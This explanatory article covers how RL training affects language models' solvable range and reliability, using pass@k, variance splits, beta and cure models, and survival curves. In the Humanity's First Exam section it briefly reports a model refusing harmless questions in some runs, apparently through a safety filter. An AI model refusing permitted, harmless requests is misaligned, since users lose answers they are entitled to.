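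Liu, Diao and colleagues raised another objection in *ProRL* (2025). They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and focused too much on mathematics, at which base models were already good. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer and on a wider range of problems, and reported that it solved tasks its base model never solved.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. The second version of the model solved 48 problems that the base model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. So ProRL did produce new successes, but more than three times as many losses.

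The effect of extra attempts varied by puzzle. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version of the ProRL model succeeded 96% of the time with one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts the trained model scored 30% and the base model 40%. On three other kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model still led at the largest number of attempts tried.

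Losses outnumbered gains in all eight trained models that Wu and colleagues compared with their starting points, but the difference was much smaller for larger models. Out of 2,950 problems, a model with 14 billion parameters gained 16 and lost 23. Stronger starting models already solve more of the problems, so they have fewer left to gain.

Training for longer also brings diminishing returns. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL's progress levelled off after 3,000 steps. Continuing with 16 attempts per problem left the model's average mathematics score at about 62.0, while 512 attempts per problem raised it to 62.9. More attempts make rare successes more likely to appear during training, but such a small rise in average score is weak evidence about the ceiling.

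### Why training loses problems

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offer an explanation for the losses that is compatible with training also creating new abilities. If a model solves a problem one time in eight, its pass@256 on that problem is practically 100%. More training on the problem can raise pass@1 but not pass@256. It also narrows the range of solutions the model tends to produce, so rare successes on other problems disappear.

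In an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of training problems solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a competition set, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Pass@256 can fall even when the model solves some new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others.

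To look for those new successes, Chen and colleagues tracked 976 problems that were not used in training. The base model failed 265 of them on all 256 attempts. After two passes through the data, the model solved 70 of those 265 at least once, but by the end it solved only 38. It also stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems the base model had solved.

Many of these changes could be due to chance. If a model's success rate on a problem stays the same across two rounds of 256 attempts, a single success is equally likely to fall in either round, but five successes would all fall in the later round only about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 newly solved problems had at least five successes at the end of training, whereas 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five before it. Chance produces gains and losses equally often, so it might explain the few clear gains but cannot explain the losses.

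Chen and colleagues' second experiment gives better evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve. They trained only on problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, using a version of the algorithm that still penalizes wrong solutions when all eight fail. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They then designed BBG, a method that gives two thirds of its weight to problems with no successes and none to those the model already solves at least half the time. The table compares BBG with GRPO.

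| Benchmark and model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 90.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500, GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500, BBG | 75.6% | 86.3% | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025, base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 26.4% | 36.9% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025, GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 36.2% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, BBG | 9.9% | 20.7% | 32.0% | 46.8% | 63.3% |

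The base model overtook GRPO between four and eight attempts on MATH-500 and at about 16 on AIME 2025. It never overtook BBG on either benchmark, but BBG's ten-point lead on AIME is three problems, and Chen and colleagues trained each model only once. On the other three benchmarks, BBG's pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's.

Even the gains at pass@1 partly reflect better answer formatting rather than better reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that scores rose, especially for base models, when they accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response. They concluded that short training partly teaches models to put answers in the place the checker reads.

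### Problems just beyond a model's reach

Several studies suggest that whether training adds abilities depends on how far the problems are from what the model can already do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports the cleanest test, because the researchers controlled everything their models had seen. They trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

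On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would expect. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped less. Both sides could therefore be right, but these models had only 100 million parameters, so the result doesn't show how often large models train on problems of suitable difficulty.

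Training can bring harder problems within a model's range when a stronger model helps. Cai and colleagues had a stronger model write solutions to about 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of the trained model's ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. They repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR left it half a point below. The gain is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding on distillation, because a stronger model supplied the missing ideas.

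*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) changed the reward instead. The model initially solved none of the problems in a family of programming tasks, and rewarding only complete solutions failed. Rewarding each passed test first, and then only complete solutions, raised pass@k by nearly 100 points. This is the clearest case of a model going from never solving a kind of task to almost always solving it, though the method needs tasks that allow partial credit.

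Tasks that involve tools may also leave more room for new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five that the base model missed, and missed one that the base model solved. Those two counts were the same for questions that needed two separate searches.

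A split of five to one is weak evidence. On 100 mathematics problems outside the training set, the model gained three and lost three. Combining the two kinds of search question gives ten gains and two losses, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. This suggests a real but small gain.

Training can help a model solve more tasks without giving it new knowledge. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) compares attempts by a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model before and after training. Before training, the model often acted on AutomationBench tasks without first finding the information it needed. After training, the share of tasks on which it never opened the email inbox or Slack fell from 74% to 41%. It also wrote its own tests more often when coding. The model could presumably do both before training, but it solved more tasks once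 it did them regularly.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes the dispute as unresolved and suggests that new behaviour may appear near the limit of what a model can do. More recently, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. Most of the detailed experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may not describe training at the leading companies.

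### When an occasional success counts as an ability

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "ability". Language models give almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts even a poor model would eventually write a correct solution. Yue et al. and Wu et al. both acknowledge this. Any claim that a problem is beyond a model should therefore specify a number of attempts. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

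Suppose a base model solves a problem 0.5% of the time. Its pass@256 is 72%, so a study of this kind would probably count the problem as one the model could already solve. If training raises the success rate to 40%, the improvement would not count as a new ability. But if the ceiling is measured at the 10% point, the problem has moved from beyond the ceiling to well within it. Reinforcement learning can therefore raise the ceiling in this sense even if Yue and colleagues are right that the base model could already produce every solution. Their results are evidence that training doesn't create entirely new solutions, but they leave open large gains on problems that the base model almost always failed.

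### Tasks that went from never to usually

METR's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 includes gains that look like a higher ceiling. Opus 4.5 failed every run on three of METR's public tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 83% of runs on one of them, which involves finding a formula that fits data, and in every run on another, the machine-learning task mentioned earlier. It still failed every run on the third.

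METR typically makes eight runs per task, which is too few to show that Opus 4.5 could not do these tasks. If its true success rate on a task is p, the chance of eight failures in a row is (1 − p)^8. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 31%, so any lower rate remains plausible. A success rate of 20% would produce eight failures about one time in six. METR would need 29 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 10%, and 299 to show that it was below 1%.

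If Opus 4.5 failed all eight runs and Opus 4.6 passed all eight, the success rate almost certainly rose, because two models with equal success rates would produce that result less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. But the rate could have risen to nearly 100% from either 0% or 25%. If it started at 25%, the task was already below Opus 4.5's ceiling, and the change was a reliability gain. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the improvement, because Opus 4.6 may differ from Opus 4.5 in more than its reinforcement learning.

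### Open problems as a test of the ceiling

Famous open problems are a harder test because nobody has a solution for a model to memorise. If an AI system solves one and a computer can check the proof, a lucky guess cannot explain the result either.

As with any record for the hardest task solved, though, the result depends partly on the number of attempts, which can't be determined from a proof. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem in a single run, 30,000 runs give it a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which a proof checker can identify. The published result would look the same as one from a model that succeeds half the time, even though the problem is far beyond the first model's 10% ceiling.

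The number of problems tried also matters. A model with a 1% chance on each of 300 open problems would solve three on average, and a company might announce only those three. People have presumably tried earlier models on famous problems many times, so extra attempts alone are less likely to explain a new success on one of them. To tell how far the ceiling rose, one would need to know how many runs were made on each problem, including the unsolved ones, and how an older model did with the same number.

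## Whether failures repeat or vary from run to run

The number of runs matters on ordinary benchmarks too, because one run per task cannot show whether a failure would happen again. Suppose models A and B both average 80%. A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while B always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If the benchmark is run again, A may solve tasks it failed before, but B will fail the same ones.

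| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |
| Tasks on which two runs disagree | 32% | 0% |

Suppose model A has an 80% chance of solving each task, while model B always solves 80% of tasks and always fails the rest. If each model attempts 100 randomly chosen tasks once, each will solve about 80. No statistical method can identify which model is which from those results, because a single run on a randomly chosen task has an 80% chance of success for both. A second run on every task would distinguish them, because A's two results would differ on about 32 tasks and B's would never differ.

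### Splitting the variance

Let p be a model's success rate on one task and P its average over all tasks, and score a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The variance of a single run on a randomly chosen task is P(1 − P), and it divides exactly into two parts:

P(1 − P) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

To check this, write M for the average of p². The average of p(1 − p) is P − M and the variance of p is M − P², so they add up to P − P². The average of p(1 − p) measures how much results vary between runs of the same task, and the variance of p measures how much the tasks differ from each other. Both models have a total variance of 0.16, which comes entirely from variation between runs for A and entirely from differences between tasks for B. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same split, calling the variation between runs prediction variance and the differences between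 tasks data variance.

One run per task is enough to estimate P, and therefore the total variance, but not how that total splits. Two runs per task are enough in principle. They disagree on a task with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the share of tasks with disagreeing runs estimates the run-to-run part. The intraclass correlation is the variance of p divided by the total variance. It is 0 for A and 1 for B, and it is the same quantity as the adjusted consistency calculated earlier from the Princeton results.

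Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts. With the more detailed prompt, about 80% of problems resulted in either five passes or five failures. The median intraclass correlation was 0.74, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On this benchmark, real models resemble B more than A.

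That affects what extra runs are good for. With N tasks and R runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / R) / N

Extra runs reduce only the uncertainty that comes from run-to-run variation. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, if the aim is to predict its score on new problems of the same kind. Treating all 495 runs as independent, a common shortcut, made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for that purpose. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate. Adding problems is therefore usually a better way to get a more precise score. Repeating runs is more useful for learning how much of the variation comes from the runs and how much from differences between problems, and two or three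 runs per problem give a rough estimate.

These figures come from one benchmark, run at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). A higher temperature or more problems of medium difficulty would probably increase the part that varies from run to run.

METR's data show the same kind of clustering. If a system's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes humans, and runs were independent, METR's fitted success curves would imply that about 60% of sets of repeated runs would either all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% did. Their most detailed model gives every task its own difficulty, but they still had to add a correlation between runs, because a system can do unexpectedly well or badly on a particular task. Much of the apparent randomness around METR's curves therefore comes from lasting differences between tasks.

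### A distribution of success rates

Statisticians often describe success rates across tasks with a beta distribution to estimate how many tasks a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, which the variance split does not show. The density at success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The average success rate is α/(α + β), and the intraclass correlation is 1/(α + β + 1). If α and β are both large, every task has a success rate near the average, as with model A. If both are far below 1, most tasks have success rates close to 0% or 100%, as with model B.

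The measures for repeated runs follow from the same two numbers:

1 − pass@k = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

pass^k = α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Two of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested show a milder version of the contrast between A and B. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 54.1%. The fitted values are α = 0.10 and β = 0.09 for Sonnet, and α = 0.28 and β = 0.24 for Gemini. Based on these values, Sonnet should pass all five runs on 44% of problems and Gemini on 36%, close to the observed 43.4% and 36.4%. Sonnet should pass at least one of five runs on 61% of problems and Gemini on 71%. Sonnet is the better choice for someone who needs the same result every time, and Gemini for someone who can check answers and retry.

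Each parameter governs one end of the distribution. For large k, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), while pass^k shrinks in proportion to k^(−β). A higher α therefore means that retries help more with hard tasks, and a lower β means that the score drops less when every run has to succeed. Both ends improved from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash, with α rising from 0.28 to 0.56 and β falling from 0.24 to 0.13.

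The fit is a compact summary, but it does not necessarily predict better than the raw results. Zhou and colleagues fitted it to half of the problems and predicted what share of the other half a model would pass on all five runs. The typical error was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for reusing the share from the first half. Differences between the two halves caused most of the error.

The method is more useful for predicting the results of thousands of attempts from a few. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit α and β to the number of successes and attempts on every task, so that no successes in 1,000 attempts counts as stronger evidence than no successes in eight. They also give more attempts to the tasks with the fewest successes, because pass@k at large k depends almost entirely on the hardest tasks. Their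 predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 attempts per task.

### Hard tasks and the growth of pass@k

Interest in such predictions grew after *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed how much weak models could improve with repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. On many benchmarks, pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, rose smoothly as k increased over several orders of magnitude, and its negative logarithm roughly followed a power law in k.

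That is puzzling, because the chance of failing any single task falls much faster with retries. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. A task with a 1% success rate has a 37% chance of remaining unsolved after 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance after 1,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower growth to the mix of tasks. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k. If there are many very hard tasks, each increase in k brings a new group within reach while leaving even harder ones behind. Suppose the density of success rates near zero is C × p^(b − 1), for some constants C and b. The unsolved share is then roughly

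C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is known. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: a power law in k implies this pattern near zero. For a beta distribution, b is α. With Gemini 2.5 Flash's α of 0.28, ten times as many attempts would cut the unsolved share by about half, and with Sonnet 4.5's α of 0.10 they would cut it by only a fifth.

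In a test of Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, the chance that every attempt at a given problem failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The distribution of success rates across problems had the long tail near zero that the theory requires. A smooth rise in pass@k can therefore come entirely from a fixed set of success rates. It is not evidence that the model learns from earlier attempts, since the attempts are independent.

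The tail is also the hardest part to measure. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the Pythia models solved none of the competitive programming problems in the CodeContests benchmark, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect this is because the models had seen little code in training. A success rate below one in 10,000 would usually look the same as zero. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used about 900 million attempts on two mathematics benchmarks, generally with at least 16,384 per problem, but success rates much below one in 16,384 were still likely to appear as zero.

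### Tasks a model never solves

A beta distribution assumes that every task has some chance of success, however small, so its pass@k eventually approaches 100%. The alternative is to let a share π of tasks be impossible for the model. Averaging over the remaining tasks,

pass@k = (1 − π) × (1 − average of (1 − p)^k)

which levels off at 1 − π. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same limit and warns that the share unsolved after 32 attempts does not identify π.

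Medical statisticians face this problem with patients who may be cured. Their mixture cure model, which Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, trace to work by Boag and by Berkson and Gage, is

S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

Here S(t) is the share of patients who have not relapsed by time t, π is the share who never will, and S_u(t) is the share of the other patients who have not relapsed by time t. If we replace time with attempts and relapse with a first success, S becomes the share of tasks still unsolved, and a cured patient corresponds to a task the model never solves.

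The evidence for a cured share is a survival curve that flattens out, which can be misleading. Putter and Andersen simulated two groups of 2,500 patients in which nobody was cured, but the risk of relapse dropped to almost zero for a time and then returned. The survival curves seemed to level off. Standard tests indicated a plateau and long enough follow-up, and the fitted model estimated cured shares of 56% and 54%. When the simulated study ran longer, the estimates fell to about 25%.

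Repeated runs of an unchanged model avoid that trap, because its chance of success on each task stays the same. It tends to solve the easier tasks first, so the rate of new successes can only fall. But a slow fall can look like a plateau, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on LeetCode illustrate. The fitted beta distribution predicts that it would solve about 75% of the problems at least once in 500 attempts, and all of them eventually. An alternative is that it can never solve a third of the problems, and its success rates on the rest follow a beta distribution with α = 0.48 and β = 0.12. This gives the same average score and nearly the same shares of problems passed at least once (61%) and every time (44%) in five runs, so five runs per problem cannot distinguish the two descriptions. But under the alternative, the model would solve only 66% of the problems in 500 attempts and could never exceed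 67%.

Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, call medical follow-up sufficient if patients who are not cured have less than, say, a 1% chance of relapsing after the study ends. An evaluator could use the same rule after choosing the lowest success rate that counts as "solvable". If that rate is 10%, a task needs 44 failed runs to count as unsolvable, compared with 29 for the 95% confidence used earlier.

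Some tasks may also be unsolvable because the tasks themselves are flawed. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-70B-Instruct never reached 100% on a set of school word problems because one reference answer was wrong.

With few runs, a plain count is often more informative than a fitted model. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks, lists how many tasks each model passed in none, some and all of eight runs. A reader can see the three groups without assuming anything about the distribution of success rates. Predicting future runs from those counts, however, requires assuming that runs of the same task are independent and that the setup stays the same.

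### Humanity's First Exam

Most of the tasks above are hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses repeated runs to measure how often leading models fail questions that take a person about a minute. METR's tasks measure this easy end of the success curve poorly.

The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family contains an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but test the same skill. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58% of the prompts include an image, and the others are text puzzles, simple arithmetic and similar tasks.

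Eighteen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered each prompt six times, without tools. Kelly and colleagues estimated pass^4 for each prompt as the share of possible sets of four runs in which every run was correct. If a model gets five of the six runs right, 5 of the 15 possible sets contain no mistake, so it scores 33%. The family score is the product of the scores for its four prompts, which is the chance that all 16 runs, four on each prompt, succeed.

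The next table gives the results for the top five models and four others. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the chance that a model fails three more times on the same prompt after failing once.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family score | Three more failures after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 59% |
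| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 63% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 52% |

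The top five models succeed 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family scores average 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on one try and by more than 29 points on the family score. Still, the family scores are much higher than they would be if failures were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right about 70% of the time if every run had the same 97.8% chance of success. It does so 92.4% of the time because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts.

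Kelly and colleagues contrast the family score with the chance of at least one success in the 16 runs, which is 100% for the top five models and at least 98.5% for all 18. They conclude that the models rarely lack the underlying ability. But one success in 16 runs across four different prompts is a very low standard. The pass@4 column is a better test because each prompt is scored separately. On that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra fails all four runs on the equivalent of about eleven prompts.

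### How much of the shortfall is persistent

Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in the family score comes from prompts that a model failed on all six runs, and half from prompts with mixed results. The persistent share appears larger in the last column of the table, usually around two thirds. The figures differ because occasional failures lower the family score sharply. A single failure in six runs adds little to a model's failure count but reduces that prompt's pass^4 by two thirds.

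Some prompts that seem to fail persistently would also succeed at least once with more runs, since a model with a 10% chance of success on a prompt will fail six times in a row more than half the time.

The variants show whether a failure extends beyond one prompt, which repeated runs of that prompt cannot. A model that lacked a skill should fail most of the prompts that test it. But among the top 12 models, failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing another in the same family, with an intraclass correlation of 0.09 to 0.20. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made any mistake, all its mistakes were on a single prompt. So a persistent failure is often specific to one picture or wording, and it may disappear if the user changes a detail.

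Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong results in 108 runs, while the other three prompts had 11 in total. Either the variant is much harder for AI models or something is wrong with it, although it passed a manual check. A second AI model reviewed the wrong answers and judged only 3% of them possibly correct or defensible.

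### What more reasoning changes

Many of these models can spend more or less effort reasoning before they answer. With more effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 35.3% to 67.6%. The chance of at least one success in a family hardly changed, but it was already at least 99% and had almost no room to rise.

Scores for single prompts allow a fairer comparison. With extra reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's pass@4 rose from 95.6% to 97.0% and its pass^4 from 84.4% to 93.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 stayed at 97.9%, while its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. For these two models, extra reasoning mostly removed run-to-run failures. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass@4 rose from 86.4% to 94.5% and its pass^4 from 71.4% to 89.2%, so both shortfalls from 100% shrank by about 60%. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the family scores of Gemini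 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

The effect also depends on the kind of question. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Extra reasoning can catch a calculation error, but it doesn't help much if the model has miscounted the objects in a picture.

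### Limits of the exam

The exam overstates how often models fail simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four runs. Each variant also had to cause a failure in a panel of up to seven models. This procedure readily keeps questions that models fail only occasionally. Even if all five models answered a prompt correctly 90% of the time, there would be an 88% chance of at least one failure in their 20 runs. The even split between persistent and run-to-run failures may partly reflect this selection, and could be different for everyday requests. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the prompts were finished, so nobody chose the prompts to make those models fail.

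Refusals count as failures, which affects only Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, and its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if refusals and the rare answers cut off by a length limit counted as correct. A refusal is still a failure for a user with a harmless question, but it is poor evidence about perception or reasoning because it usually comes from a safety filter.

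The exam also has no human score for consistency. Human raters answered the final original prompts correctly 90.8% of the time, but nobody asked them to repeat a question or try the variants. If their errors were independent, a person would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. People may also repeat their mistakes, which would make the true figure higher. So a family score below 100% doesn't show that a model is less consistent than a person.

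### Successive models from OpenAI

Kelly and colleagues also tested older models, so their results track OpenAI's models over several releases. The table gives failure rates, all at the highest effort tested.

| Model | Fails a single run | Fails all four runs | Fails at least one of four | Fails at least one of 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8% | 8.5% | 18.1% | 45.8% |
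| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 7.6% |

The failure rate for families fell to less than a sixth of its starting value within about seven months, between GPT-5.5's release in April 2026 and Kelly and colleagues' publication of the exam in November. GPT-5.5 was on the panel that selected the prompts, which probably lowers its score. GPT-5.6 Sol was not on the panel, and comparing it with GPT-6.2 Astra still shows a sixfold fall in failure rates, both for families and for single runs. On these easy questions, consistency did not lag behind average success, although it did in the Princeton results on longer agent tasks.

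The last step, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, looks like a nearly pure reliability gain. The share of prompts failed on all four runs stayed at about 2%, while the share with at least one failure halved. Like model B, GPT-6.2 Astra either always passes or always fails nearly every prompt. One might have expected a general rise in ability to fix some of the persistent failures too. The dozen or so prompts that still fail on every run may be much harder for these models than the rest, or a few may have wrong reference answers. The counts are small, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

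Other developers' models improved in different ways. From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of prompts failed on all four runs fell from 7.8% to 3.0%, and the share failed at least once fell proportionally more, from 26.9% to 6.2%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the selection panel. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, neither of which was on the panel, the share failed on all four runs fell by 59%, from 14.2% to 5.8%, while the share failed at least once fell by 47%, from 23.2% to 12.2%.

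## How failure accumulates over longer tasks

The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* take a person about a minute, so an evaluator loses little by recording only whether each answer is right. On a ten-hour task, however, an agent can do six hours of good work and then make a mistake that ruins all of it. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics behind life tables, can describe this. Completing a task that takes a person time t counts as surviving to t, and the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. The hazard rates at every point determine the success curve, and therefore both the system's reliability and its ceiling.

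### A constant hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has roughly the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human work. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through the first h minutes then has a 50% chance of getting through the next h. It completes tasks of length 2h 25% of the time and tasks of length 3h 12.5% of the time. In general,

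S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

so the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

p-horizon = h × ln p / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon is about a third (0.32) of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth, and the 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth. Success falls to 10% after 3.3 half-lives.

Under this model, the hazard alone sets both reliability and the ceiling, so no improvement can raise one without the other. Halving the hazard doubles the 99%, 50% and 10% horizons. In the web version of the paper, Ord adds that for a success curve of any shape, all the horizons lengthen by the same factor if and only if the hazard falls by that factor at every point. METR's original paper put the doubling times of the 50% and 80% horizons at 212 and 213 days, which Ord took as a sign that the hazard was halving about every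 seven months on tasks of all lengths.

His explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent has to complete every one. This would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The evidence for a constant rate was thin. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, but he did no formal test. METR's later data fit less well. Under a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but in the earlier table of eight systems it was between 3.9 and 10.3 times as long. Errors in the human times explain part of the gap, since METR (2026) expects them to lower 80% horizons. The people METR tested were even further from the prediction.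 They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would give them a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### A hazard that changes with task length

The usual next step in survival analysis is the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

The hazard is now proportional to t^(κ − 1). It is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1, as in a machine that wears out, and falls if κ is below 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter every time t doubles. The horizons become

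p-horizon = h × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/κ)

For the 80% horizon, the number in brackets is 0.32. A lower κ raises it to a higher power, which makes it smaller, so the 80% horizon shrinks while the 50% horizon stays the same. For the 10% horizon, the number in brackets is 3.3, so a lower κ makes the horizon longer. The table shows the effect on an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Shape κ | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | 10% horizon |
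|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 minutes | 3 h 13 min | 33 hours |
| 0.9 | 5.4 minutes | 2 h 50 min | 38 hours |
| 0.6 | 31 seconds | 1 h 31 min | 74 hours |
| 0.37 | 0.4 seconds | 28 min | 257 hours |

The shape κ therefore plays the same role as the slope in METR's logistic curve. Raising h shifts the whole success curve towards longer tasks, while lowering κ raises the ceiling but reduces reliability.

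In a January blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but the shape had no clear link to model size. On this evidence, progress has moved the curve without changing its shape, as the one-ability view predicts. The findings barely changed when Hamilton reran the analysis in February, after METR released new data that included Claude Opus 4.5.

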